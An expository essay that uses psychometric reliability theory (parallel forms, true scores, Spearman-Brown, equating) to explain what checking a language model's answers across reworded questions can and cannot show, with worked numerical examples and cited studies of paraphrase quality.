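# Parallel-forms reliability as a model for paraphrase checks on AI answers

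## Paraphrase checks, reliability and validity

A paraphrase check tests an AI model's answer when there is no answer key. The checker asks the same question in several wordings and treats agreement among the replies as a sign that the answer is right. Psychometrics, the science of mental testing, has a similar but much older procedure. Testers give one group of people two versions of a test and compare the two sets of scores. If the scores match closely, the testers conclude that they are reliable, but not that they are correct. They use a separate term, validity, for how well the scores support the conclusions drawn from them.

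Take a question with a short factual answer. A checker might put it to a large language model (a program that has learned from a great mass of text to continue a piece of writing, and that answers questions in this way) in four wordings:

- In what year did the Suez Canal open?
- The Suez Canal opened in which year?
- What was the opening year of the Suez Canal?
- I need the year in which the Suez Canal opened. What is it?

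Suppose that all four replies are 1869, which is the right year. The checker can see that the replies match, but she does not know that they are right, because anyone who could look up the year would not need the check. If the model had replied 1867 four times, she would have had the same result.

To conclude from the matching answers that "the canal opened in 1869", she first has to assume that the answers would also match for fair wordings she did not try. Trying more wordings gives her more reason to assume this. She then has to infer that the stable answer is true, and more wordings alone help little with that. She also needs some reason to think that answers that stay the same under rewording tend to be true, which the check does not provide.

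Disagreement is easier to interpret. If the replies are 1869, 1869, 1867 and 1871, at least two are wrong, since the canal opened in only one year. The checker can know this without an answer key, provided that the four wordings ask the same thing.

Each wording in a paraphrase check needs its own fresh session, because earlier replies in a conversation become part of the text that the model continues. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review due in the 2027 volume of the *Annual Review of Psychology*, describes the resulting pressure towards coherence: if an accident of phrasing drove the first reply, later ones may agree with it only because they follow it. The checker also needs a rule for what counts as the same answer. "November 1869" and "1869" presumably match, but "the late 1860s" is harder to judge. She also has to allow for chance, because models usually choose their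 words partly at random and can reply differently to the same wording. If she asks each wording once and gets 1869 and 1867, she cannot tell whether the wording or chance caused the difference. Resampling, which means asking several times in exactly the same wording, shows how much the replies can vary by chance alone.

### Reliable and valid

Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, a chapter of the field's main handbook, define reliability in the broad sense as the consistency of scores over replications of a measurement procedure. A measurement is reliable in this sense if repeating it gives the same result.

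The usual example of a measurement that is perfectly reliable but always wrong is a thermometer that reads two degrees too high. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, also uses it. In a room at 20 degrees, the thermometer shows 22 every time. The two degrees are a systematic error, a departure from the correct value that recurs at every reading. If the display also flickered between 21.9 and 22.1, the flicker would be random error, the kind that lowers reliability.

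The term "true score" can mislead newcomers. Test theorists use it for the average that a person would get over endless independent repetitions. For the thermometer, that average is 22. Lee and Harris note that this definition rules out a "platonic" reading, in which the true score would be the real amount of whatever the test is meant to measure. If we treat years as scores, a model that replies 1867 to nearly every wording has a true score close to 1867, regardless of the canal's actual history. In the same account, bias can reduce validity without affecting reliability. It can even raise the reliability coefficient (a number, normally between 0 and 1, that summarises consistency) if the size of the bias differs among test-takers and an analyst includes that variation, because it then counts as variation in true scores rather than as error.

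Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the intended reading of a score. The main American reference is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the professional associations AERA (educational research), APA (psychology) and NCME (educational measurement). The current edition dates from 2014, and a joint committee has been working on a revision, according to a conference notice from AERA and NCME. The standards treat validity as a property of how a score is interpreted for a particular use, so it is a mistake to call a test valid without saying for what. Lin argues that a scale that works for people does not stay valid just because a language model can give plausible answers to it, since changing the respondent changes what the score could mean.

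The same readings can support one interpretation but not another. The faulty thermometer can't establish that a room is at 22 degrees, but it can show that the room has warmed by three degrees since breakfast, because the constant error cancels when one reading is subtracted from the other. Similarly, four matching replies about the Suez Canal are decent evidence that the model tends to give 1869 however the question is phrased. The claim that the canal opened in 1869 is a different interpretation of those replies and needs its own evidence.

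Reliability does limit validity, though. Lin gives the example of a thermometer that shows 98.6, then 103.2, then 95.1 degrees Fahrenheit for one healthy person, and nobody could diagnose a fever with it. If a test has a reliability of 0.40, its scores cannot correlate with even a perfectly measured outcome at more than the square root of 0.40, about 0.63. Raising the reliability raises the maximum possible correlation but may not change the actual one.

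### Four kinds of reliability

Lee and Harris stress that there is no universally correct definition of a replication. The investigator decides what may vary from one measurement to the next, and that decision determines what counts as error. Testers have four classical choices, and each has a usual counterpart in work with language models.

| Kind of reliability | What varies when people take a test | Usual counterpart with a language model |
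|---|---|---|
| Test-retest | The occasion: the same people take the same test again | Resampling: the same wording several times |
| Parallel forms | The version: the same people take two equivalent tests | Paraphrase: the same question in different wordings |
| Internal consistency | The items within one test | Related questions whose answers should fit together |
| Inter-rater | The person who does the scoring | Several judges, human or machine, who grade the same answers |

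A good result on one row provides little evidence about the others. Lee and Harris describe an investigator who wants to know whether applicants to a degree programme would keep their rank order with different questions on a different day. An internal-consistency figure from a single sitting leaves out variation between days, so it will probably make the reliability look better than it is. The same mistake is easy to make with a model. Twenty identical replies to one wording of the Suez question show that chance plays a small part for that wording, but they don't show how the model would answer a reworded question.

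Writers on AI do not fully agree on the counterparts of the classical types of reliability, especially test-retest. Stanford AIMS Lab treats the run-to-run variation of a model's output as the closest analogue of classical test-retest error. In *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) instead propose retraining the model from a different random starting point or on different data, or testing it at different points in time. Sampling repeatedly from the same model fits the paraphrase check better, because the checker has one finished model and cannot retrain it.

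Many models have a temperature setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. At zero, the model should always choose the likeliest word, but Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that replies can still differ because of small numerical differences in the computation, changes to the servers, or updates that the provider does not announce. Resampling can also show perfect agreement when the model has answered only once, because some research software stores a reply and returns it when the identical question is asked again. A temperature of zero also does not stop wording from affecting the answer, so a model can answer one phrasing with 1869 every time and another with 1867 every time.

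Related questions also test a model's consistency, but unlike paraphrases, they are new questions with new answers. For example, a model that gives 1869 as the year the Suez Canal opened should answer six when asked "How many years had the Suez Canal been open when Britain bought Egypt's shares in it in 1875?" A model could fail this test through bad subtraction. *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023) makes the distinction explicitly. According to the paper, most earlier work on language models and psychological questionnaires had looked at consistency between questions. The study instead tested, as a paraphrase check does, whether the answer to a single question changes when the phrasing changes slightly.

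Van der Wal and colleagues caution that a test made up entirely of copies of one item would be perfectly consistent and, for that reason, worthless. They were writing about the items within a test, but the same concern applies to paraphrases that differ only by a comma.

When replies contain more than a name or a year, a person or another model has to judge whether they give the same answer. Judges can differ, so poor agreement among the replies may reflect differences in grading.

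### How the idea reached language models

Giving mental tests to machines is an old idea. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, trace it to a 1964 program that could solve parts of intelligence tests, and to the "psychometric AI" of the early 2000s, whose advocates wanted systems that would excel at every established test of mental ability. Researchers only later borrowed the methods psychometricians use to judge the quality of a test.

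Van der Wal and colleagues did this for measures of bias, such as sets of sentence pairs in which only one sentence fits a stereotype. They worried that nobody knew how reliable such measures were or what they measured, so they looked to psychometrics for methods. Researchers were giving models the same sentence pairs under different instructions, such as "Which of the provided options is more realistic?" or "Which sentence better reflects reality?" If the instructions mean the same thing, a model should give the same answer to each pair under all of them. Earlier results suggested that models often do not, so Van der Wal and colleagues urged researchers to evaluate the instructions as parallel forms of one test and improve them.

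Van der Wal and colleagues cautioned that every transfer of a measurement concept from people to models involves what they call a translation step, in which someone has to decide what stands in for the test-taker, the rater or the second occasion, and reasonable people decide differently. One research team had compared several bias measures and described this as inter-rater reliability, treating the measures as the raters. Van der Wal and colleagues thought it was really a test of validity, because it showed whether different instruments capture the same thing.

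Coda-Forno and colleagues soon took up the approach. They gave 12 language models an anxiety questionnaire in alternate forms and with the answer options shuffled, and found acceptable reliability for six of them, according to *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025). *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) uses the term "parallel-forms reliability" itself, to mean consistent results from two equivalent versions of a test, which may differ only in phrasing. The purpose is to examine how sensitive a model is to its prompt, the text that the user enters.

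Lin's two papers, which first circulated in 2025, give the most usable definition of parallel-forms reliability: consistency across prompts that mean the same but differ in wording. In one experiment Lin describes, researchers gave models moral dilemmas and found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent moral preferences. Lin concludes that in such cases the instrument is measuring features of the prompt. The workflow paper therefore recommends varying the framing of the question, the labels, the order of the options and the punctuation, and checking how far the scores move. For test-retest reliability, it suggests repeating the whole instrument between 5 and 100 times, or until the average score is precise enough, say to within 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

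All of this concerns a model's score on a questionnaire or set of test items, and whether that score would stay the same if the wording changed. A paraphrase check tests one answer to one question, and a reliable score does not guarantee much about any single answer. Suppose a model picks the stereotyped sentence in 600 of 1,000 pairs under one instruction, and again in 600 under another. The bias score is the same, but the two sets of 600 may have only 200 pairs in common, in which case the model changed its answer on 800 of the 1,000. The checker with her question about the canal has only one answer, so evidence that total scores are stable does not show that her answer would stay the same if she reworded the question.

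Lin separates research that studies a language model itself from research that uses one as a tool to study something else. Someone who asks a model when the Suez Canal opened wants to know about the canal, so she is using the model as a tool. For tools, Lin asks for robustness to changes in the prompt, accuracy against a given criterion and, where the model gives probabilities, that they match how often it is right. A paraphrase check can show robustness, but people use one precisely when they have no criterion for testing accuracy.

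## How two forms of a test reveal its random error

Classical test theory, the account of test scores that most psychologists learn, begins with a short equation:

X = T + E

X is the observed score from one sitting. T is the person's true score, her average over endless independent repetitions, and E is the random error in that sitting, X minus T. The tester sees only X, and so can't tell whether a pupil who scores 54 has a true score of 50 and was lucky by 4 points, or has a true score of 60 and was unlucky by 6.

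*Psychometric Methods* (Price, 2017) describes an invented test-taker who has a 40 per cent chance of scoring 15 on a 25-item test, an 18 per cent chance of scoring 14, and smaller chances of other scores from 7 to 20. Her true score is the average of these possible scores, weighted by their chances. It comes to 14.02, which she cannot score on any single day.

A tester cannot work out E for one pupil from one score, but with a group of pupils and a second version of the test, she can work out how large the errors typically are. Charles Spearman laid the groundwork for this in 1904, and Lord and Novick's *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (1968) gave the theory its standard form.

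### From two columns of marks to one ratio

Suppose a school gives all its pupils two versions of an arithmetic test, form 1 and form 2. The variance of a set of marks is their average squared distance from the mean, so it is large when pupils' marks differ a lot. The covariance of the two sets of marks is positive when pupils who score above average on one form tend to score above average on the other, and zero when there is no such tendency. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) gives the correlation, which cannot exceed 1.

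Assume that each pupil has the same true score on both forms. Her two marks are then

X1 = T + E1

X2 = T + E2

and the covariance between the two sets of marks multiplies out, much as a pair of brackets does in school algebra, into four terms:

Cov(X1, X2) = Var(T) + Cov(T, E2) + Cov(E1, T) + Cov(E1, E2)

Var(T) appears because the covariance of anything with itself is its variance. The two middle terms are zero if errors are unrelated to true scores, that is, if strong pupils are no luckier than weak ones. *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (Borsboom, 2003) explains that this follows from the definitions, because T is the pupil's own average, so her errors average out to zero whether T is high or low. The last term is zero if the errors are unrelated to each other, so that a pupil who was lucky on form 1 is no more likely than anyone else to be lucky on form 2. This is an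 assumption that can fail, but if it holds, only Var(T) remains.

To turn this into a correlation, the tester divides by the two standard deviations. Because errors are unrelated to true scores, the variance of each set of marks is the sum of its parts: Var(T) + Var(E1) for form 1, and Var(T) + Var(E2) for form 2. The remaining assumption is that the errors are equally large on both forms, so that Var(E1) = Var(E2). Both sets of marks then have the same variance, Var(X), and multiplying their standard deviations gives Var(X) again:

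Correlation(X1, X2) = Var(T) / Var(X)

The ratio on the right is the reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from true scores. Nobody can observe T, so nobody can calculate the ratio directly, but anyone with the two columns of marks can calculate the correlation on the left.

If the marks on each form have a variance of 100 and the two forms correlate at 0.60, then 60 of the 100 comes from differences in true scores and 40 from random error. The square root of 40 is about 6.3, so a pupil's mark typically lies about six points from her true score. The school now knows the typical size of the error, but still cannot tell which pupils were lucky.

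The reliability of 0.60 depends on the pupils as well as the test. If the school gave the same forms only to its top set, whose true scores might have a variance of 10, the errors would be as large as before but the reliability would drop to 10/50, or 0.20.

### Forms that are not quite parallel

Parallel forms give each person the same true score and have equal error variances. Tau-equivalent forms (tau is psychometricians' symbol for the true score) also give each person the same true score, but their error variances may differ. Congeneric forms need only have true scores that correlate perfectly, so one form may be harder than the other or spread people's true scores out more.

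If the school's forms are only tau-equivalent, the correlation between them doesn't give the reliability of either form. For example, if the true-score variance stays at 60 but form 2 has an error variance of 90, form 1 has a reliability of 0.60 and form 2 has 0.40, while the two forms correlate at 60/√(100 × 150), or about 0.49. The school can still find both reliabilities by dividing the covariance, which is still 60, by each form's own variance. This doesn't work with congeneric forms, because their covariance also depends on how the two scales compare. With a third form, the school can find the reliability of form 1 by multiplying its correlation with form 2 by its correlation with form 3, then dividing by the correlation between forms 2 and 3.

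Parallel forms should have equal means and equal variances, and three or more of them should all correlate equally with one another. Testers can check for these properties, but Borsboom writes that in practice they don't, and that the search for parallel forms of psychological tests had so far failed. He also doubts that two different tests can be parallel even in principle. A true score is an average over repetitions of one particular test, so each test has its own true score, and two that are equal today may differ tomorrow. He imagines a population in which each person's height and weight come out as the same number. The correlation between the tape measure and the scales could then serve as an estimate of the scales' reliability, although the two instruments measure different things.

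The algebra holds despite this objection because it requires only that the numbers be equal, but the objection does mean that someone has to show they are. In a paraphrase check, asking a fixed model again in the same wording meets this condition automatically, but using a new wording may not.

### Errors that both forms share

Suppose that the school gives both forms on one afternoon. A pupil who slept badly loses marks on form 1 and loses marks on form 2 as well. On another day she would have slept well and someone else badly, so if the school wants to know how good its pupils usually are, the bad night counts as error. But the errors on the two forms now go together, and the last of the four terms in the covariance is no longer zero:

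Correlation(X1, X2) = (Var(T) + Cov(E1, E2)) / Var(X)

Suppose half of the error variance of 40 comes from how pupils felt that afternoon, which affects both forms, and the other half comes from guesses and slips that differ between the forms. The covariance of the errors is then 20, and the correlation is (60 + 20)/100, or 0.80. The school would report a reliability of 0.80 instead of the actual 0.60, because it counted the variance from how pupils felt as true-score variance.

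The school cannot detect this from the marks, because the forms would also correlate at 0.80 if the true scores had a variance of 80 and the errors an unshared variance of 20. A third form given the same afternoon would not help, since it would correlate at 0.80 with the other two in either case. The school has to change what the forms have in common. If it gives form 2 a week later, and nobody's arithmetic has changed, the correlation falls to 0.60.

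Errors on the two forms can also run in opposite directions. If pupils who try hardest on form 1 are too tired to do well on form 2, the covariance of the errors is negative and the correlation between the forms is too low.

The replies in a paraphrase check can share an error when the checker asks all her wordings in one conversation. Suppose that a model, asked in a fresh session when the Suez Canal opened, answers 1869 with a probability of 80 per cent and 1867 with a probability of 20 per cent, whichever wording she uses, and that it always repeats its first answer within a conversation. If she asks four wordings in one conversation, she has a one in five chance of getting 1867 all four times, because only the first reply is a separate draw. With four fresh sessions, the chance would be 0.2⁴, or one in 625.

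Replies from fresh sessions can still share an error. If the model can search the web, it may find the same faulty page in all four sessions, and the replies will agree on a mistake that disappears when someone corrects the page.

A mistake that the model picked up in training is harder to classify as true score or error. It recurs in every session with that model, so it is part of the true score if a repetition means a new session. Van der Wal and colleagues would count retraining the model as a repetition. Under that definition, a mistake peculiar to one training run is an error that all sessions with the resulting model share. Under either definition, the mistake raises the agreement between sessions and makes the model look more reliable.

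### Adding more forms

If one form leaves too much random error, a tester can give several and add up the marks. Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published a formula for how much this helps in the *British Journal of Psychology* in 1910. Brown had spent an important part of his doctoral dissertation criticising Spearman's work.

A pupil takes k parallel forms. Her total is k × T plus the sum of k errors. Multiplying a quantity by k multiplies its variance by k², so the true scores contribute k² × Var(T) to the variance of the totals. The errors contribute only k × Var(E), because the variances of unrelated quantities simply add up. Good luck on one form partly cancels bad luck on another. The reliability of the total is therefore

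k² × Var(T) / (k² × Var(T) + k × Var(E))

Now let r stand for the reliability of a single form. Dividing the top and bottom by k × Var(X) turns Var(T) into r and Var(E) into 1 − r, which gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

Reliability of k forms = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For four forms with a reliability of 0.60 each, this is 2.4/2.8, or 0.86. The school's figures give the same result. If the school averages four marks per pupil, the true-score variance stays at 60 while the error variance falls from 40 to 10, and 60/70 is 0.86. Raising reliability to 0.95 would take 13 forms, and 0.99 would take 66.

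Testers often use the formula on a single test. They split it into two halves, correlate the marks on the halves, and calculate the reliability of the whole test. If the halves correlate at 0.60, the whole test has a reliability of 0.75.

All this depends on the errors being unrelated to one another. In the example of the single afternoon, averaging four forms reduces the error due to guesses and slips from 20 to 5, but the other 20 remain because a pupil's bad night's sleep affects all four forms. The reliability is 60/85, or 0.71, and no number of forms can raise it above 60/80, or 0.75. A school that did not suspect a shared error would put the observed correlation of 0.80 into the formula and expect a reliability of 0.94.

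| Number of forms | Reliability if the forms share no error | Reliability if they share half of the error variance | Reliability the school would expect from a correlation of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 13 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

The formula applies to totals and averages, such as a model's average score over several versions of a questionnaire. A checker who takes the most common year among four answers is not averaging, so she cannot use this table to work out how confident to be. In both cases, adding more wordings does not cancel an error that affects them all.

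### The true score is an average

The idea of a true value with errors scattered around it came to psychology from astronomy. An astronomer who measures a distant planet's position many times gets slightly different readings, because the weather and the instrument vary. If readings are as likely to be too high as too low, their average settles near the planet's real position. In 1888 Francis Ysidro Edgeworth applied the same reasoning to the marking of student essays. He proposed treating the mean judgement of competent critics as the true judgement, and each critic's departure from it as error. But an essay's mark, unlike a planet's position, has no independent true value that the average could approach.

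Lord and Novick define the true score as the expected value of the observed score, which means its long-run average, so errors average zero by definition. The astronomer instead assumes that errors average zero around the real position, and that assumption may be false. An instrument with a constant error, such as the thermometer that reads two degrees too high, violates the astronomer's assumption but is consistent with classical test theory.

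Psychologists often overlook this. Borsboom quotes one textbook's explanation that "the true score is the construct we are attempting to measure" (a construct is an attribute such as intelligence). Klein and Cleary criticised this "platonic" reading in 1967. It stretches the definition of a true score and in some cases contradicts the rest of the theory.

Borsboom shows this with an example adapted from Lord and Novick. Doctors test patients for Alzheimer's disease and record 1 for a positive result and 0 for a negative one. The test is positive for 80 per cent of patients who have the disease and negative for 70 per cent of those who do not. If a patient with the disease could take the test endlessly, her results would average 0.80, so that is her true score, even though her actual disease status is 1. A patient without the disease has a true score of 0.30 and an actual status of 0.

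Suppose we use 1 and 0 as the true scores. The errors of patients with the disease then average −0.20, because their results can only be too low, and the errors of the others average +0.30, because theirs can only be too high. Errors are now related to true scores, but the derivation of reliability assumes they are not. If half of the patients have the disease, these true scores have a variance of 0.25 and the test results have a variance of 0.2475, so the "reliability" comes out slightly above 1, which is impossible for a share of the variance. With the proper true scores, it is about 0.25.

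Joreskog, Linn and Werts (1971), in *A Congeneric Model for Platonic True Scores*, tried to settle a dispute between Klein and Cleary on one side and Levy on the other. In their model, true scores take only two values, and errors still average zero and are unrelated to those scores. The Alzheimer's example shows one way to reconcile the idea of a true score as a fact with the idea of it as a long-run average. If D is 1 when the patient has the disease and 0 when she does not, her expected result is 0.30 + 0.50 × D. This long-run average depends on whether she has the disease, but the equation treats the two as separate quantities.

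The same confusion affects how researchers use reliability. Random error makes the correlation between two tests lower than the correlation between their true scores. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, so a correlation of 0.30 between two tests with reliabilities of 0.60 becomes 0.50. Schmidt and Hunter argued in 1999 that researchers should routinely make this correction when they test theories. In *True scores, latent variables, and constructs*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2002) disputed Schmidt and Hunter's claim that the result is a correlation between constructs. In the example, 0.50 estimates the correlation between two sets of long-run averages, whatever those averages reflect.

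True scores need not reflect anything of interest. Borsboom makes up a test with three items: whether the person would like to be a military leader, an arithmetic problem, and whether the person is over six feet tall. The tester adds up the answers and multiplies the total by the number of letters in the person's name. Everyone has a true score on this test, and it is probably very reliable, because scores vary a lot between people and little between occasions.

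When there is a correct value, the true score is that value plus any systematic error. If C is the correct value and B the systematic error, then

X = C + B + E

Two parallel forms let the tester estimate the variance of E, but they don't let her separate C from B, because neither changes between forms. If a model nearly always says the Suez Canal opened in 1867 instead of 1869, B is about −2, but the checker can't detect this by comparing the model's answers to paraphrases.

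### Wiping the respondent's memory

Nobody can sit a test endlessly, and even a few repetitions distort the scores, because people remember their earlier answers, learn and get tired. To explain what the long-run average means, Lord and Novick borrowed a thought experiment that Lazarsfeld had published in 1959. An interviewer asks a Mr Brown whether he favours the United Nations, then "washes his brains" and asks him again, many times over. Mr Brown is not certain what he thinks, so he sometimes answers yes and sometimes no. The proportion of yes answers is an estimate of his true score. Because he remembers none of his earlier answers, they cannot influence later ones, and the errors are unrelated to one another.

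Borsboom argues that Mr Brown would have to travel back in time before each question, as well as have his memory wiped. Testers also use true scores to measure how people change between two dates, so each true score has to belong to one moment. Borsboom also describes an alternative by Rozeboom, who imagined making many copies of each person and testing each copy once.

Neither version explains why Mr Brown's answers should vary. If nothing changes between askings, the randomness must lie in Mr Brown, which Borsboom finds mysterious and compares to quantum mechanics. If everything may change, Mr Brown might have to answer under water or in the middle of a tennis match, and even influences that testers regard as systematic would count as random error. If only some things change, the tester has to choose them, and her choice determines what counts as random error. Borsboom concludes that a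 person's true score is best thought of as a fiction.

A checker can come close to carrying out the experiment with a language model. Each fresh session starts from the same trained model and the same text, and keeps nothing from the session before. She can also run many sessions at once, which amounts to having Rozeboom's copies. The answers vary because the software draws each word at random, using probabilities that the model computes. The probability that a given model will answer 1869 to a given wording is therefore a definite quantity, which the checker can estimate by counting. If 160 of 200 fresh sessions give 1869, her estimate is 0.80, and it is probably within six percentage points of the true figure. Classical test theory fits models better in this respect than the people psychologists devised it for, because it assumes that errors are unrelated. That assumption is nearly true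 of separate sessions, while testers of people can only hope to approximate it.

The checker still has to make sure that each session is fresh and the model stays the same. Some chat services carry notes from a user's earlier conversations into new ones, so starting a new session does not clear the model's memory. Many also insert the current date or other hidden instructions before the user's question, so sessions on different days may not start from the same text. And if the provider updates the model after the first hundred sessions, the 200 replies come from two versions of the model, and their average is not the true score of either version.

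## Whether reworded questions are parallel forms

A checker who rewords her question cannot assume that the true score stays the same. Test makers have the same problem whenever they write a new version of a test, but they don't deal with it by paraphrasing.

### How test makers build a second form

Test makers start from a content plan, which lists how many questions the test will have on each topic, what kind they will be, and roughly how hard. Writers then produce different questions to fill the same plan. The test makers try the questions out on people, drop the ones that work badly, and assemble forms that match in content and, as closely as possible, in difficulty.

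The forms still come out slightly unequal. Levine (1955) concluded in *Equating the Score Scales of Alternate Forms*, a report on College Board tests, that test construction was not precise enough to produce forms with equivalent score scales. Test makers therefore needed an experiment to work out how to adjust the scores. They still do this and call the adjustment equating.

The handbook chapter *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes the usual ways to collect the data. In the simplest, one group takes both forms. Because people get tired or improve with practice, testers may have half the group take the forms in the opposite order. Testers can also divide people at random into two groups and give each group one form, so that, apart from chance, any difference between the averages comes from the forms. If the groups may differ in ability, perhaps because they take the test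 in different years, both also answer a common set of "anchor" questions. The results on these questions show how much of the difference is due to the people.

In Levine's definition, two parallel forms are equated when their means are equal and their standard deviations are equal for a single group. Suppose that all the pupils in a school take both forms of an arithmetic test. Form 1 has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, while form 2 is harder, with a mean of 44 and a standard deviation of 8. The school can convert marks on form 2 to the scale of form 1:

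Equated mark = 50 + (10/8) × (mark on form 2 − 44)

A pupil who scores 52 on form 2 is one standard deviation above the mean, so her equated mark is 60.

Equating corrects small differences in difficulty, but it does not help if the forms cover different topics or contain very different amounts of random error. Multiplying the marks on form 2 by 10/8 also multiplies the errors in them by 10/8, and it leaves the correlation between the forms unchanged.

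### Another question or the same one

One line of the school's content plan might be "find a price after a percentage discount". For this line, a test maker could write two problems:

- A coat costs £80, and the shop takes 25 per cent off. What is the new price?
- A bicycle costs £150, and the shop takes 30 per cent off. What is the new price?

Someone who paraphrased the first problem would keep the coat and both numbers:

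- What does an £80 coat cost after a reduction of 25 per cent?

A pupil might understand discounts but believe that a quarter of 80 is 25. She would answer £55 to both wordings of the coat problem, so the school would see the same wrong answer twice. If it gave her the coat and bicycle problems instead, she would get the coat wrong but the bicycle right, at £105, because her false belief doesn't affect that calculation. The school would then learn that a single problem is a poor guide to her skill.

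The school needs an answer key to find this out. The correct answers to the two problems are £60 and £105, so the school cannot compare the pupil's answers directly. It has to mark them first and then compare the marks. A checker without a key cannot do this, so she uses paraphrases, which should all have the same correct answer, and compares the answers themselves. However, she loses the variety of content that test makers get from writing new questions.

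Van der Wal and colleagues also hesitate to equate rewording with parallel forms. They discuss researchers who tested measures of bias by changing word lists to plurals or capitals, or by rewriting sentences without changing their meaning. They describe this only as "something akin to" parallel-form reliability, because the researchers altered the versions to test whether the reasoning behind the original measure held up, not to create parallel forms. Van der Wal and colleagues do see a use for real parallel forms with language models, because a model may have been trained on a published test, much as a pupil may have heard the questions from a friend.

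### Wordings that are too alike

Boyle (1991), in *Does item homogeneity indicate internal consistency or item redundancy in psychometric scales?*, objected to calling strong correlations among a test's items "internal consistency", because such correlations may also mean that "essentially the same item is rephrased in several different ways". The extreme case is Van der Wal and colleagues' test, which is made up of copies of one item.

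The psychologist Raymond Cattell called a cluster of items that repeat one another a "bloated specific". The term comes from factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many items by a few underlying traits. Analysts divide the variation in the answers to each item into a part shared with other items, a part specific to that item, and random error. Suppose an anxiety questionnaire has one item about public speaking. Any variation peculiar to public speaking stays in that item's specific part. If the author adds "I dread giving a speech" and "Talking to an audience frightens me", all three items share that variation and correlate strongly, so an analyst can mistake a narrow fear for a broad trait.

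The discount problems show what this does to reliability. Suppose that marks on each problem have a variance of 100. Skill with percentages accounts for 30, things that matter only for that problem (such as what a pupil believes about a quarter of 80) account for another 30, and random slips for 40. Two different problems share only the skill, so they correlate at 0.30. Two wordings of one problem share the skill and the peculiarities, so they correlate at 0.60. The school could use four different problems or one problem in four wordings:

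| Test | Correlation between two items | Reliability from the Spearman-Brown formula | Share of the variance in totals due to skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four different problems | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| One problem in four wordings | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.43 |

A school that looked only at reliability would choose the four wordings, although they are a worse measure of skill with percentages.

A checker who asks a model when the Suez Canal opened wants to know how it would answer fair wordings she has not tried, but does not need to test it on other canals. Near-copies cover few of those wordings. Suppose the model tends to answer 1867 when the question contains the word "opened", but 1869, the correct year, when it contains "inauguration". Four wordings built around "opened" will tend to produce the same mistake, just as a bad night's sleep affects both tests taken on the same afternoon. The agreement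 between the answers then overstates how stable the answer is.

Paraphrases from a language model can be less varied than their number suggests. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) audited 400 paraphrases written by a small model, two for each of 200 questions. For 138 of the questions, the two paraphrases were identical, even though the model's settings allowed some randomness in word choice. This happened with 96 per cent of simple sums such as "What is 8 × 6?", presumably because there are few natural ways to reword them.

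For eight of the 50 longer word problems, the rewording was exactly the same as the original. The models always chose their most likely next word, so their answers to both versions had to match. On the other 42 problems, one model gave the same answer to a paraphrase as to the original 79 per cent of the time. Including the eight identical cases raises this to 82 per cent. The increase is small here, but it would grow with the share of duplicates.

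### Wordings that ask something else

A paraphrase can also change the meaning of the original question. If the model gives a different answer for that reason, the disagreement isn't evidence that the model is unstable.

A paraphrase can easily lose words that express doubt. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five language models paraphrase 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model, shown each pair in both orders, judged whether the original or the paraphrase sounded more certain. Depending on the model that wrote them, 37.5 to 64 per cent of the scientific paraphrases and 24 to 38 per cent of the radiology paraphrases differed in certainty from the original. In most cases the models were more likely to add certainty than to remove it. One radiology report listed a lung disease among the possible explanations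 for a feature on a chest X-ray, but the paraphrase gave the disease as the cause.

These percentages include slight changes, which people find hard to judge. Belem and colleagues showed 240 of the pairs to human judges, who agreed only weakly with one another. The judging model was closer to their consensus than the average person was, which is somewhat reassuring. The researchers chose half of the radiology sentences because they contained a word such as "suggests", so the rate might be lower in ordinary radiology reports. All the sentences were statements, so the rates for questions may differ.

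The same slip in a question can change its correct answer, though. "Might this feature be due to the disease?" and "Is this feature due to the disease?" differ by only a word or two, but given the original report, the correct answer to the first is yes and the correct answer to the second is that the report doesn't establish it. A model that answers both correctly will look unstable in a paraphrase check, while one that says yes to both will look stable despite getting the second wrong.

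Belem and colleagues found that instructions to the paraphrasing model reduced these changes without eliminating them. Making the model always choose its most likely next word led to more of them. Repeated paraphrasing also increased them in medical text. Claude 4.5 Haiku had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of the examples after one round and 40 per cent after five. A checker who wants five wordings should therefore paraphrase the original question each time, not the previous paraphrase.

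Some questions are ambiguous before they are reworded. "When was the Suez Canal built?" can mean the year digging began (1859) or the year the canal opened (1869), and a slight rewording may switch a model from one reading to the other.

In their audit, Singh and colleagues compared the numbers in each of the 400 paraphrases with those in the original. The numbers differed in 13 paraphrases (3.25 per cent), but all 13 expressed an equivalent quantity, as when "a decade" became "10 years". Singh and colleagues conclude that changes of meaning are rare. Their comparison only partly supports this, because it would miss a paraphrase that turned "Ann has 5 more apples than Tom" into "Tom has 5 more apples than Ann". They also found six paraphrases that broke off mid-sentence, all of the longer word problems.

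Some of the paraphrases included the result of a reasoning step that the original problem left to the model. One original problem described someone with five pen pals who stopped writing to two of them, and the paraphrase referred to "the remaining 3". A model that reads the paraphrase no longer has to subtract. If it gets the original wrong and the paraphrase right, the two answers differ because the paraphrase was easier. Singh and colleagues had not shown the paraphrasing model the correct answers, but it still worked out a step.

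One of the two models tested in this study also wrote the paraphrases. A model that misreads a question may write its misreading into the paraphrase and then give the same wrong answer to both. Its answers would then agree more closely than if an independent writer had paraphrased the questions.

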